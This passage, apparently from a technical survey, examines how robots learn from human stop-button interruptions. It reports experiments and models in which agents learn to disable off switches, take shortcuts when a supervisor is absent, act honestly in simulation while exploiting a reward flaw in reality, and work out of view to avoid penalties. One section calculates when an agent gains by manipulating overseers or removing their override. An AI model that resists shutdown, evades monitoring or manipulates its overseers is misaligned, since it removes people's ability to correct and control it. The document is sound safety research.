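The 67% comes from 0.2 × 0.982 = 0.196 for A and 0.8 × 0.119 = 0.095 for B, since 0.196/(0.196 + 0.095) is about 0.67.

Not pressing the switch is stronger evidence here than pressing it. A press multiplies the odds of A by about 8, while no press divides them by about 49. Under the model, she would almost never fail to stop an action worth −4, but would wrongly stop one worth +2 about one time in eight.

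All of this assumes she is watching. If she watches only half the time, independently of what the arm does, silence has a probability of 51% under A and 94% under B, and belief in A falls only to about 12%. A press still raises belief in A to 67%, because her inattention halves the chance of a press under both hypotheses.

The robot also needs to know how her lapses are spread over time. Suppose it clears ten such glasses and she never presses. If she has an independent 50% chance of watching each time, its belief in A drops to about 0.05%. But if there is a 50% chance that she left the room before the first glass, ten silences leave the belief at about 16%, which is higher than after one silence. Even someone who wanted the glasses cleared would probably have pressed by mistake at least once in ten, so the long silence is mainly evidence that she has left. *DQN-TAMER* (2018), which trains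 agents on live human feedback, allows for both random gaps in the feedback and the person leaving for good.

Her attention may also depend on what the arm does. If she always looks up under A when she sees a hand closing on the glass, but still watches only half the time under B, a press raises belief in A to about 80%, and no press lowers it to 0.5% again.

### Why she pressed

The formula compares freezing with the robot's planned trajectory, which she can't see. Perhaps the arm was going to pass behind the glass to pick up a fork, and she thought it was reaching for the glass. Her press made sense for the movement she expected, but the robot counts it as evidence against fetching the fork.

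Jeon and colleagues use a person's expectations to model praise and punishment, because experiments show that people judge a robot against what they expected of it. In their model, a punishment means that the trajectory the person expected was better than the one she saw. A designer could also treat the person's silence as standing for the trajectory she expected, but the robot would then have to guess what that trajectory was.

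She may also press for a reason unrelated to the arm, such as a ringing phone. If this happens one time in ten regardless of what the arm is doing, a press raises belief in A to only 54%. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) studies human terminations that, like these, needn't align with the reward.

People can also have unrelated reasons for not pressing the switch. *It was Tragic* (2025), a study of how people react to a robot's shutdown, reviews experiments in which participants hesitated more to switch off an intelligent, pleasant robot and tended to leave a robot on when it protested emotionally. A robot that applied the formula to these people would wrongly count their reluctance as approval of its actions.

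### When she pressed

The two-option formula also ignores the fact that she could have pressed earlier. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, instead assume that she sees the whole planned trajectory and chooses where to end it. The probability that she picks time t is

P(t | r) = e^(β·r(ξ up to t)) / Σₖ e^(β·r(ξ up to k))

where the sum runs over every possible stopping time k, including the end of the task.

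Suppose the arm was going to clear two plates and then the glass, and she stops it just before the glass. One hypothesis is that each plate is worth +1 to her and the glass −4. Another is that she wants nothing cleared, so each plate is worth −1 and the glass −4. The two-option formula gives a press before the glass a probability of 98% under both hypotheses, so the robot can't tell them apart. With β = 1 and four possible stopping points, the timing formula gives that press a probability of 66% under the first hypothesis and 9% under the second, because someone who wanted nothing cleared would probably have stopped the arm before the first plate.

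This version scores only the part of the trajectory that the robot completed, not the time it then spends standing still. If every second carries a penalty, an early stop therefore scores higher than in the version by Jeon and colleagues, where the robot keeps accumulating penalties after it stops.

*MAVRL* (2026), a method for learning rewards from several kinds of feedback, also models when the stop happens. It assumes that a supervisor ends a run once performance has fallen below an acceptable level. If a recording ends without a stop, the method treats the stopping time as right-censored, meaning that any stop would have come after the recording ended. This is more cautious than taking the lack of a stop as approval of the whole task.

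### Stops compared with other feedback

The method also applies to other kinds of feedback, which makes them easy to compare. The table shows what each kind implies about the reward if the person never errs.

| Feedback | Her options | What her choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two trajectories that the robot shows her | The one she picks is at least as good as the other |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory that she could have shown | Hers is at least as good as all the others |
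| Correction | Every push that she could have given the arm | The adjusted trajectory is at least as good as any other push would have produced |
| Stop | Pressing or doing nothing | Freezing here is at least as good as carrying on |

A stop is mathematically a comparison between two trajectories, but one of them is always the robot frozen in place. The arm can learn from a stop that grasping the glass is worse than doing nothing, but not whether the person would like the glass moved more slowly, moved later or left where it is. If she pushes the arm to slow it down instead, it can learn that she wants the glass moved more slowly.

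Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measure the difference in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as distance from the goal or contact with lava, and that a perfectly rational teacher gives the feedback. Each piece of feedback then rules out some combinations of weights. They prove that a stop can constrain the weights only through features that appear along the interrupted trajectory. For example, if the arm was never going near the cat, stopping it gives no information about how much she minds it doing so.

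With five pieces of feedback of a single type, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible weights in a small gridworld and stops left the largest. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest set, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons do better than unlimited feedback of any of the other three types. (The printed definition for stops includes every possible stop, even one that the teacher would never make. The proof needs only the stops that she would make.)

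But people don't press stop buttons at random moments, which can make up for some of the weakness. In a second test, agents had to reach a goal without entering lava, and a program drew feedback at random from many layouts. Rewards learned from stops did better on new layouts than rewards learned from comparisons. The lava was the most important thing to learn about, and stops clustered just before the agent entered it, while the two randomly chosen trajectories in a comparison seldom differed in how much lava they touched.

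When Larian and colleagues' algorithm chose its own lessons, it learned a nearly perfect reward from any type of feedback. In the lava task, however, it needed stops from 12 different layouts on average, compared with 5.5 for demonstrations and 7.5 for comparisons. In a plainer gridworld, it needed slightly fewer layouts with stops than with comparisons. Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if another environment involves trade-offs that never arise in the first. For example, years of stops in one kitchen might not show what a robot arm should do in another.

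### Choosing the switch over a push

If she can also push the arm, the robot can learn from her choosing the button over a push. Suppose carrying on is worth −4 and freezing is worth 0. A push that slows the arm is worth +2 if she wants the glass handled gently, and −4 if she wants it left alone. With β = 1 and only a button, she presses 98% of the time in both cases. If she can also push, she presses 12% of the time when she wants gentle handling and 96% of the time when she wants the glass left alone. If the robot initially thought the two cases equally likely, a press then makes it 89% sure that it should leave the glass alone.

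Jeon and colleagues call this decision a meta-choice and model it in two stages. The person first chooses a type of feedback, with a rationality coefficient β₀, and then chooses what to do within that type. The researchers tested this model on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without crossing lava. In one layout, every available correction led through the lava, so switching the robot off was the better choice. A robot that took the unused corrections into account became more certain that lava was bad. In another layout, a correction was better, and because the simulated human hadn't used the switch, the robot inferred that reaching the goal mattered. Robots that reasoned this way performed better in new environments, especially when β₀ was high.

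The method did badly when the simulated human picked the type of feedback at random and the robot assumed that the pick was deliberate. Jeon and colleagues advise dropping this assumption for people who choose poorly between types, which may well include someone who lunges at a button because it is nearest. Jeon and colleagues also suggest adding the person's effort to the model, since a heavy robot arm is hard to push.

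### Options she never had

A robot can also be wrong about which options she was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

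They simulated such errors with demonstrations in four gridworlds that contained lava, and measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the true choice set. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, but the averages varied widely:

- When the best option was in both sets and the robot's set was the larger one, the error helped slightly. The reverse error, in which the robot's set was too small, did equally slight harm. Freedman and colleagues prove that these effects cancel out on average if the person would choose the same option from either set and each set is equally likely to be hers.
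- When the best option was missing from the person's set and the robot's set contained all of hers, the average loss was 0.23.
- When the best option was missing from her set and each set also contained options that the other lacked, the average loss was 2.06, and the worst case was 24.7.

The largest losses occur when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set. In one case, the simulated human had only two poor routes available and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contained that route and several better ones, so the robot concluded that she wanted a long walk through lava, the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, which makes this error less likely.

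This advice doesn't help much with a stop button. Assuming a larger set of options protects the robot from the worst inference only if the person had at least two options, and with a button she often has only one. If she is across the kitchen and can't reach it, she can only stay silent. A robot that assumes she could have pressed it lowers its belief in A from 20% to 0.5%, even if A is true, when it should stay at 20%. If a fire alarm obliges her to switch everything off, she can't let the arm continue, and a robot that doesn't know this raises its belief in A to 67%, even if the arm was doing exactly what she wanted. In both cases, the robot already assumes more options than she has, so it needs evidence about whether she was free to choose, such as where she was standing or whether an alarm was ringing.

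### Errors in the model of her behaviour

Even if the robot considers the right options, it may be wrong about how she chooses between them. The simplest such error is a wrong β, which makes the robot infer too much or too little from a press. After an accidental press, the robot's belief in A rises to 67% if it assumes β = 1, but to 99% if it assumes β = 3.

Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a designer who is unsure about β should guess low. They prove that if the person never errs, her true reward function remains among the best explanations of her choices whatever β the robot assumes. If she does err, the probability that the robot's model assigns to her mistake under her true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. In their simulations with stops, comparisons and demonstrations, overestimating β likewise did much more harm than underestimating it.

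By contrast, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that a wrong β does no lasting harm if the robot has unlimited observations of how a person behaves in every situation. The error only rescales the estimated rewards, as it does for the maximum-likelihood robot of Milli and colleagues. The advice to guess low still matters for a robot that has seen only a few stops.

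Skalse and Abate also work out which other errors the standard models tolerate:

- A model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no errors at all.
- The noisily rational model still identifies the best policies if, in every situation, the person chooses the best action more often than any other. It identifies the full ranking of policies only if β is the sole error.
- Neither model tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong picture of what each action leads to.

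A jumpy person who usually stops fast, harmless movements doesn't meet the condition on choosing the best action, even though the condition seems mild. More data wouldn't help, because she would keep stopping those movements.

The discount factor makes stops hard to interpret because the robot has to know how far ahead she was looking when she pressed the switch. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most methods assume people discount the future at a constant rate, although many behavioural studies suggest they don't.

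The 2023 results count a learned reward as either equivalent to the true one or not, so they can't distinguish a slight error from a disastrous one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies identically. The paper proves that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor, or in the assumed effects of actions, can produce a distance of at least 0.5. A tiny error in the robot's estimate of how often the person takes each action can produce a distance close to 1.

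For example, suppose β is 1. She presses 49.75% of the time if clearing the glass is worth 0.01 to her, and 50.25% of the time if it is worth −0.01. A robot that misjudges the frequency by half a percentage point gets the sign of the reward wrong.

In this case, the mistake does her almost no harm. The distance measure ignores the size of the stakes, and the theorems concern the worst reward function a robot might face, so they don't show that typical errors are large. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their measure is strict and that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the problems. The theorems still rule out a general guarantee that a nearly correct model of the human leads to a nearly correct reward.

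It is hard to learn the model of the human from the same data as the reward. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner which looks for the simplest combination of reward function and human model will always face degenerate solutions that fit the data. For example, her presses are equally consistent with her disliking what the robot does and with her liking it but reliably pressing the wrong button.

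### Simulated stops

None of these studies checks the off-feedback formula against stops made by people. Jeon and colleagues and Ghosal and colleagues used programs that pressed the button with the probabilities their models gave, and Larian and colleagues used a simulated teacher who never erred. Such experiments can show how much a robot would learn if the model were right, but not whether the model is right. *MAVRL* remarks that stops are common in practice but have received little attention as a signal for learning rewards.

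Ghosal and colleagues ran a small study in which seven people gave comparisons and demonstrations, but no stops. The experimenters gave participants the reward functions to work towards, so they could estimate β from the participants' mistakes. For demonstrations, which had deliberately slippery controls, the estimated β led to better inferences than the usual default of 1. For comparisons it made little difference, because people answered almost perfectly. The same procedure would work for a stop button. Participants would supervise a robot under a known reward function, and the experimenters would count how often participants stopped good actions and let bad ones through.

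## Theory: ignoring, penalising or interpreting interruptions

A robot sometimes shouldn't learn anything about reward from a stop, though the formulas for off feedback assume that it should. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so the trip earns 0. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, and a robot that learns from them will stay indoors, even though the person stopped it only to keep it dry and still wants the boxes.

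Orseau and Armstrong therefore want a robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They assume that the designer has written a correct reward function, so the robot can learn nothing about its task from being stopped. The off-switch game starts from the opposite assumption. A designer who thinks stops do contain information can penalise the robot for each one, or have it treat each one as evidence of what the person wants. These choices give the robot very different reasons to work in a supervisor's view or out of it.

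### Learning as if nobody had intervened

Orseau and Armstrong's interruption scheme has three parts:

- an initiation function, which picks out when to interrupt, such as when the robot nears a cliff or an operator sends a signal
- an interruption policy, which is what the robot does when interrupted, such as standing still or backing away
- a number θ between 0 and 1, the probability that the robot obeys an interruption once someone has called for it

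An interruption replaces the robot's action but does not change its observations, so its records look as if the robot had decided to stop.

Suppose a robot carries dishes to the kitchen. The short route through the hallway is worth 10, and the long route through the garden is worth 8. On half of the hallway trips, someone stops the robot midway, and the trip is then worth 0. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that could learn which route to take. Both keep a table of Q-values, which estimate how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After a step that earns reward r and leads to a new situation s′, they move the old estimate towards a target:

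- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q-value of any action in s′)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q-value of the action that the robot actually took in s′)

Here γ is the discount factor, which we can set to 1. Midway along the hallway, carrying on leads to 10 and stopping leads to 0.

| Algorithm | Learned value of entering the hallway | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10, the better of the two actions | Hallway |
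| Sarsa | 5, the average of what happened | Garden |
| Safe Sarsa | 10, the value of the action the robot would have chosen | Hallway |

Sarsa learns the value of the behaviour that includes the interruptions, so it learns to avoid the place where they happen. Orseau and Armstrong's fix, Safe Sarsa, replaces the action the robot took with one drawn from the robot's own policy, as if nobody had interfered.

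Q-learning passes this test only if the records are right. If they show the robot carrying on when someone had stopped it, carrying on will seem to lead to 0 half the time. The value of carrying on then falls to 5, and Q-learning chooses the garden too.

Researchers first attributed the difference to Q-learning being off-policy, meaning that it can learn about the best policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is on-policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that the difference depends instead on whether the algorithm updates as if the robot's chosen actions will go ahead. Their Virtual Sarsa, which uses the same repair as Safe Sarsa, ignores interruptions even though it is on-policy. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep the ones that collect the most reward, don't update this way. They can learn both to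 avoid places where people interrupt and to choose actions that don't trigger an interruption, whereas ordinary Sarsa can learn only to avoid the places.

Because the Q-learning robot ignores interruptions, it keeps using the hallway and gets 5 per trip, when the garden would give it 8. It also never learns why people stop it. If a baby is crawling about in the hallway, each stop is good evidence that the reward function has left something out, but the robot ignores this evidence.

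### Why the robot must sometimes disobey

If the robot obeyed every interruption from the start, and someone always stopped it in the same spot, it would never learn what lies beyond that spot. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the robot tries every action in every situation infinitely often. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ, the probability that the robot obeys an interruption, rise slowly towards 1.

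Suppose that on its nth visit to a situation, the robot explores at random with probability c/√n and disregards an interruption with probability c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants. The chance that it does both is cc′/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the robot never stops trying actions. If both probabilities fell as 1/n, the chance of doing both would fall as 1/n². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, so the robot might try some actions only a few times and never correct a wrong estimate.

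With c′ = 1, the robot ignores 10% of interruptions on its hundredth visit and 1% on its ten-thousandth, which is a serious drawback in an emergency stop. A designer can avoid this by training the robot first, fixing its policy and only then making it obey every interruption. The problem remains for a robot that keeps learning while people supervise it.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a version of the result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. They offer it as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent would have to resist shutdown. The proof covers one specially built agent and applies to its average behaviour in the long run. They leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be made safe in this way.

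They also leave open what to do about scheduled interruptions. If the power goes off at two every morning, people would want the robot to put the wine glass down first. A robot that learns as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to.

Recent guidance concentrates on the mechanism for stopping an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers put shutdown and override controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. Such controls can ensure that each intervention takes effect, but they don't determine what the agent learns from it.

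A stop can also affect a robot through its memory. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) studies drones whose policy carries a hidden state, a running summary of what has happened. After a temporary override, this hidden state held less information about the task, and the drone was more likely to collide once it regained control. Three redesigned policies were more robust to overrides and flew as well as the original when there were none.

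### Tests in small grid worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) included an early test in its set of simple environments for checking safety properties. In the off-switch environment, an agent walks through a narrow corridor to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point with each step. One tile has a 50% chance of triggering an interruption that holds the agent in place until the episode ends. A button off the direct path disables the interruption, so an agent maximising reward should detour to press it.

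Leike and colleagues trained two agents for a million steps each. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to disable the interruption. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, did not, as the theory predicts. To get this result, they had to change Rainbow's code so that it learned from the action the interruption imposed instead of the one the agent had proposed. This is the record-keeping problem from the hallway example, and it arose even though the test's designers, including Orseau, knew the theory.

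Another of their environments shows what an agent loses by ignoring interference. The agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points on its way to gold worth 50, but most of its later moves are then random. Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms on the off-switch task and on a smaller version of the whisky task:

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
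| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm handled both the supervisor's overrides and the drunkenness correctly. Q-learning plans as if its chosen moves will go ahead in either case. A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by recording the override as a changed action and the drunken stumbling as the environment's response to the agent's choice. But the designer then has to know in advance which kinds of interference the agent should ignore.

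### Several robots learning together

A robot can also learn from interruptions to other robots. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam often takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam is afraid to use his brake even on snow, although it still works.

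When several agents learn together, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so El Mhamdi and colleagues drop the requirement that each agent reach an optimal policy. Instead, they require that interruptions still let agents explore enough and don't change what an agent learns from a given situation and action. They prove that agents using a rule such as Q-learning meet both conditions if they observe everyone's actions and learn values for combinations of actions.

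Interruptions can distort what agents learn if they track only their own actions. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. Operators keep forcing the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. The first agent finds that playing 0 almost never earns a point, and can't tell that the second agent was forced to play 1. El Mhamdi and colleagues propose signalling to every agent when any agent has been interrupted, and deleting those steps from the training data.

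Deleting data is safe here because an interruption depends on the situation and not on how the step turns out. If the system deleted every step that ended in a certain room, the agents would learn as if they couldn't reach that room. The results are proofs about agents that store their values in tables, and El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to later work. They expect θ can rise faster in practice, because the slow schedules guard against an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step.

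### Charging for each intervention

Penalising interventions is a simple choice for a designer who wants them to change the robot's behaviour but doesn't want to model the person. RLIF, the main algorithm that does this, learns from interventions without a task reward.

Suppose each intervention costs the robot 1 point and nothing else earns or costs anything. The best policy is then the one that leads to the fewest interventions. For an arm clearing glasses, let m be the share of glasses it mishandles, n the chance that the woman supervising it notices a mishandled glass in time to stop the arm, and f the chance that she stops it when nothing is wrong. The expected number of interventions per glass is

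m·n + (1 − m)·f

The table compares four ways of working, all with f = 5%.

| How the arm works | m | n | Interventions per 100 glasses | Mishandled glasses she doesn't stop, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20% | 90% | 22 | 2 |
| Half as many mistakes | 10% | 90% | 13.5 | 1 |
| Same mistakes, half as visible | 20% | 45% | 13 | 11 |
| Twice as many mistakes, rarely visible | 40% | 20% | 11 | 32 |

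The last arm scores best under the penalty, although it does the most damage. This can happen even if the arm has no concept of hiding. If it happens to turn its back to her on some trips, those trips score better, and training makes them more common.

If she noticed every mistake and never stopped the arm without cause, the formula would reduce to m, and the penalty would measure exactly what she cares about. So the method can work well when her attention is good and the robot can't affect it. It also needs no prior over rewards and no rationality coefficient, so it is much easier to build than a Bayesian learner.

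The arm can also score perfectly by standing still, if she intervenes only when it moves. Adding a task reward fixes this, but then the size of the penalty matters. A fixed penalty is the same for dropping a fork as for spilling red wine on the carpet. If the penalty is smaller than what the arm gains from the behaviour she objects to, the arm does better by accepting it and carrying on.

The designer must also apply the penalty to the action that the person interrupted, or to an earlier one, for it to affect the robot's choices. If the designer records the stop as the robot's choice and penalises that choice, Q-learning lowers only the value of stopping and leaves the value of the hallway at 10.

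Leike and colleagues built a world in which an agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor is present, and none if the supervisor is absent. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections as a remedy, which would help only if the agent couldn't predict them.

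In the other experiment, by Langlois and Everitt, a supervisor tests an agent in simulation before letting it do the real task. In the real task, the agent gets 2 points for honest work and 3 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In simulation, it gets 0 and 1. If the agent chooses the real task and its policy would exploit the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent loses 3 points. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which is to behave honestly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody checks, and exploited the flaw there. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both simulation and reality, and the supervisor kept catching it.

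All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave these results. Langlois and Everitt say the low-scoring Q-learning agent is arguably the most desirable, since its failures make the faulty reward obvious. This seems right as long as someone looks at the failures and fixes the reward, because the agent won't improve by itself.

### The same stop as evidence

A robot that treats being stopped as evidence about the woman's reward assumes that she has that reward in mind whether or not she intervenes. If she wants the wine glass left alone, clearing it is just as bad when she can't see the robot do it.

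In the earlier example, clearing the glass is worth −4 to her with a probability of 20% and +2 with a probability of 80%, and β is 1. If she is watching, she presses the button 98% of the time when clearing is worth −4 and 12% of the time when it is worth +2, or 29% overall. Now the arm can either clear the glass in front of her or wait until her back is turned. The table shows what each option is worth by the robot's own calculation. For the robot that ignores stops, clearing a glass has a fixed reward of 1.

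| How the robot treats a stop | In her view | Behind her back | What it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Pays a penalty of 1 | −0.29 | 0 | Behind her back |
| Treats it as evidence and defers | 1.39 | 0.8 | In her view |

The last row follows the same logic as the off-switch game. When she can't see the arm, it gets the plain average, 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. When she can, most of the bad cases drop out of the average because she stops them.

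The evidence can also help with later decisions. Good's result about free information holds because whatever the robot would do without a piece of evidence, it can still do after receiving it:

E[max E(R | evidence)] ≥ max E(R)

where R is the reward from an action and each "max" picks the best action.

A Bayesian robot can't expect to make itself more confident that she wants the glass cleared, either. If she presses the button, its belief that she wants the glass left alone rises from 20% to 67%. If she doesn't, it falls to 0.5%. Weighting these by how often each happens gives 0.29 × 67% + 0.71 × 0.5%, which is 20% again. Blocking the button would leave the belief at 20%, the same as this average.

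This protection depends on the model of the human, and it disappears once the robot is certain.

### Answers that the robot can choose

The argument also assumes that evidence reveals a reward that is already there. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when the robot's actions help determine which reward function it learns. In its example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 and succeeding as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it does better by asking its mother, even though it learns nothing from her answer.

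Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not alter. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one may still let the agent cheat. Suppose a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each colour's victory is still the goal half the time, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

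They tested the career example in a small grid, where the agent could walk to either parent, to the money or to a stethoscope, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. They treated the mother's answer as correct. A standard agent adopted the answer of whichever parent it asked first, and averaged the two goals if it asked neither. A "counterfactual" agent pursued the goal its mother would have given it if it had gone straight to her.

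| What the agent expects | What the standard agent does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Asks its mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Avoids asking and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Every combination is equally likely | Asks its father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The second row is the most relevant to a stop button. The agent knows what answer it would get, but until it hears that answer, its goal gives half weight to being a banker, so the money counts for 5. It doesn't ask, because it would lose that value if it did.

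A kitchen robot could have the same fault. Suppose its planning software correctly predicts that the woman won't see what happens behind the toaster, while its learning software counts every silence as approval. Each time it works behind the toaster, its belief that she wants the glass left alone drops from 20% to 0.5%, whatever she wants. The average of its possible later beliefs is no longer 20%, so the robot can make its plans seem approved by choosing where to carry them out. If its learning software allowed for her not seeing, silence behind the toaster would leave the belief at 20%, and the robot would gain nothing by working there.

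The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. With a stop button, the robot might pursue the reward that the human's presses would have indicated if the robot had always worked in plain view. Someone has to define that default and the meaning of the presses before the robot starts. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process which people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. This is awkward because people want stop buttons partly so they can change their minds about what the machine should do.

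### Override as a cost

An agent may count human intervention as a loss even if no designer has attached a penalty to it. *The Veto Variable* models this with what it calls a "settled" agent, which has a fixed goal and doesn't expect an intervention to teach it anything about that goal or to catch any of its mistakes. If the agent would achieve X* without any override, v is the chance of an override and L is the expected loss from one, then it expects to achieve X* − vL. With X* = 100, v = 10% and L = 60, the discount d = vL is 6.

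The agent can accept this discount, make itself indispensable, influence the people who hold the override, or remove their power. The paper calculates the gain from each alternative to accepting it as

R = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d)

where q is the chance of success, Δ is the part of the discount that success would recover, c is the cost of trying, p is the chance of provoking an intervention and d′ is the expected loss from that intervention. Suppose an attempt to influence the overseers has an even chance of recovering 4 points, costs 0.5 and risks an intervention that would cost 80. If the risk is 5%, R is −2.2 and the agent does better to comply. If it is 1%, R is about +0.8. As with an intervention penalty, the agent's behaviour depends on how likely people are to notice.

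The paper argues that a goal of promoting human welfare wouldn't reliably prevent this. Killing everyone would defeat such a goal, but manipulating a few overseers would barely affect total welfare. The paper roughly estimates 20,000 overseers among 8.1 billion people, or about 2.5 in a million. The argument assumes that the goal adds up everyone's welfare equally and counts only the overseers' own loss from the manipulation. It fails if the goal forbids ever violating the overseers' autonomy, or if it values everyone's control over the system.

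*The Veto Variable* acknowledges that its central claim is nearly true by definition once its conditions are met, and it presents the idea that trained systems are settled by default as a conjecture. The calculation changes if the agent expects to make mistakes that its overseers would catch. If those mistakes would lose it 8 points, escaping the override would save it 6 points but lose it 8. Even an agent completely sure of its goal could then have a reason to keep the override working, though the reason weakens as the agent becomes more competent and expects fewer corrections.

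## Experiments with programmed supervisors

When a robot arm learns badly from a person pressing its stop button, the cause may be poor evidence from her or the robot's poor use of good evidence. Researchers can't tell which by watching, because nobody knows exactly why she pressed the button when she did. Many therefore replace her with a program that follows a rule they have written. They can make the program slower, less skilled or more careless while keeping everything else the same, and measure how much worse the robot learns.

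### RLIF

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, the algorithm that later work on avoiding interventions builds on. Its premise is that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision is right to intervene, but a car that copied her would learn to brake at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid getting so close to a collision.

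The rival methods train a robot to copy an expert. Behavioural cloning uses recordings of the expert. Small errors then take the robot into situations that the recordings don't cover, where it makes more errors, and the total can grow with the square of the task's length. DAgger lets the robot act and asks the expert what she would have done in the situations it reached, which reduces the growth in errors to being proportional to the task's length. In a variant, HG-DAgger, the expert takes over whenever she sees fit. The robot trains on her corrective actions, so it learns to be clumsy if they are clumsy.

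RLIF learns from the moment she takes over:

- The robot acts while the supervisor watches.
- If she intervenes, the robot's last action before the intervention gets a reward of −1. Every other step gets 0.
- She may steer for a few steps before handing control back.
- All the steps go into a memory, including hers, and the robot trains on the whole memory to collect as much reward as possible.

The last step needs an off-policy algorithm, because the memory mixes the robot's current behaviour with its old behaviour and the supervisor's. Luo and colleagues used an existing one, RLPD, unmodified. Like Q-learning, it counts later rewards in an action's value, so the penalty also lowers the value of earlier actions that lead to it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalised action is worth −1, and an action ten steps earlier that leads inevitably to it is worth about −0.90. If an alternative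 at that earlier point leads to no intervention, it is worth 0, and the robot learns to choose it.

Without a task reward, what the robot learns depends on when the supervisor intervenes. Luo and colleagues programmed two main rules for this. Under the random rule, she takes over at random moments. Under the value-based rule, she acts with one policy and judges with a separate value function, so she can judge actions well even if she performs the task badly. If she judges the robot's action to be worth less than about 97% of her own, she intervenes about 95% of the time. Otherwise, she intervenes by mistake about 5% of the time.

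### Strong and weak experts

The simulated tasks were turning a pen with a 24-joint robot hand, walking on two legs and hopping. For the pen task, the table gives success rates in per cent. For the other two, a score of 100 matches a reference expert. The "expert" column shows how well the supervisor's own policy performs.

| Task | Expert | RLIF, value-based | RLIF, random | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
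|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 58 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 | 71 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

With value-based interventions, RLIF lost little performance when the expert got worse, except on the pen, while the copying methods lost most of theirs. Behavioural cloning on the starting recordings alone scored 54 on the pen, 44 on the walker and 65 on the hopper, so the DAgger robots did worse with the weakest experts' corrections than they would have with none. HG-DAgger beat RLIF on the walker, scoring 113, when the strong expert took over at random and controlled 85% of the steps.

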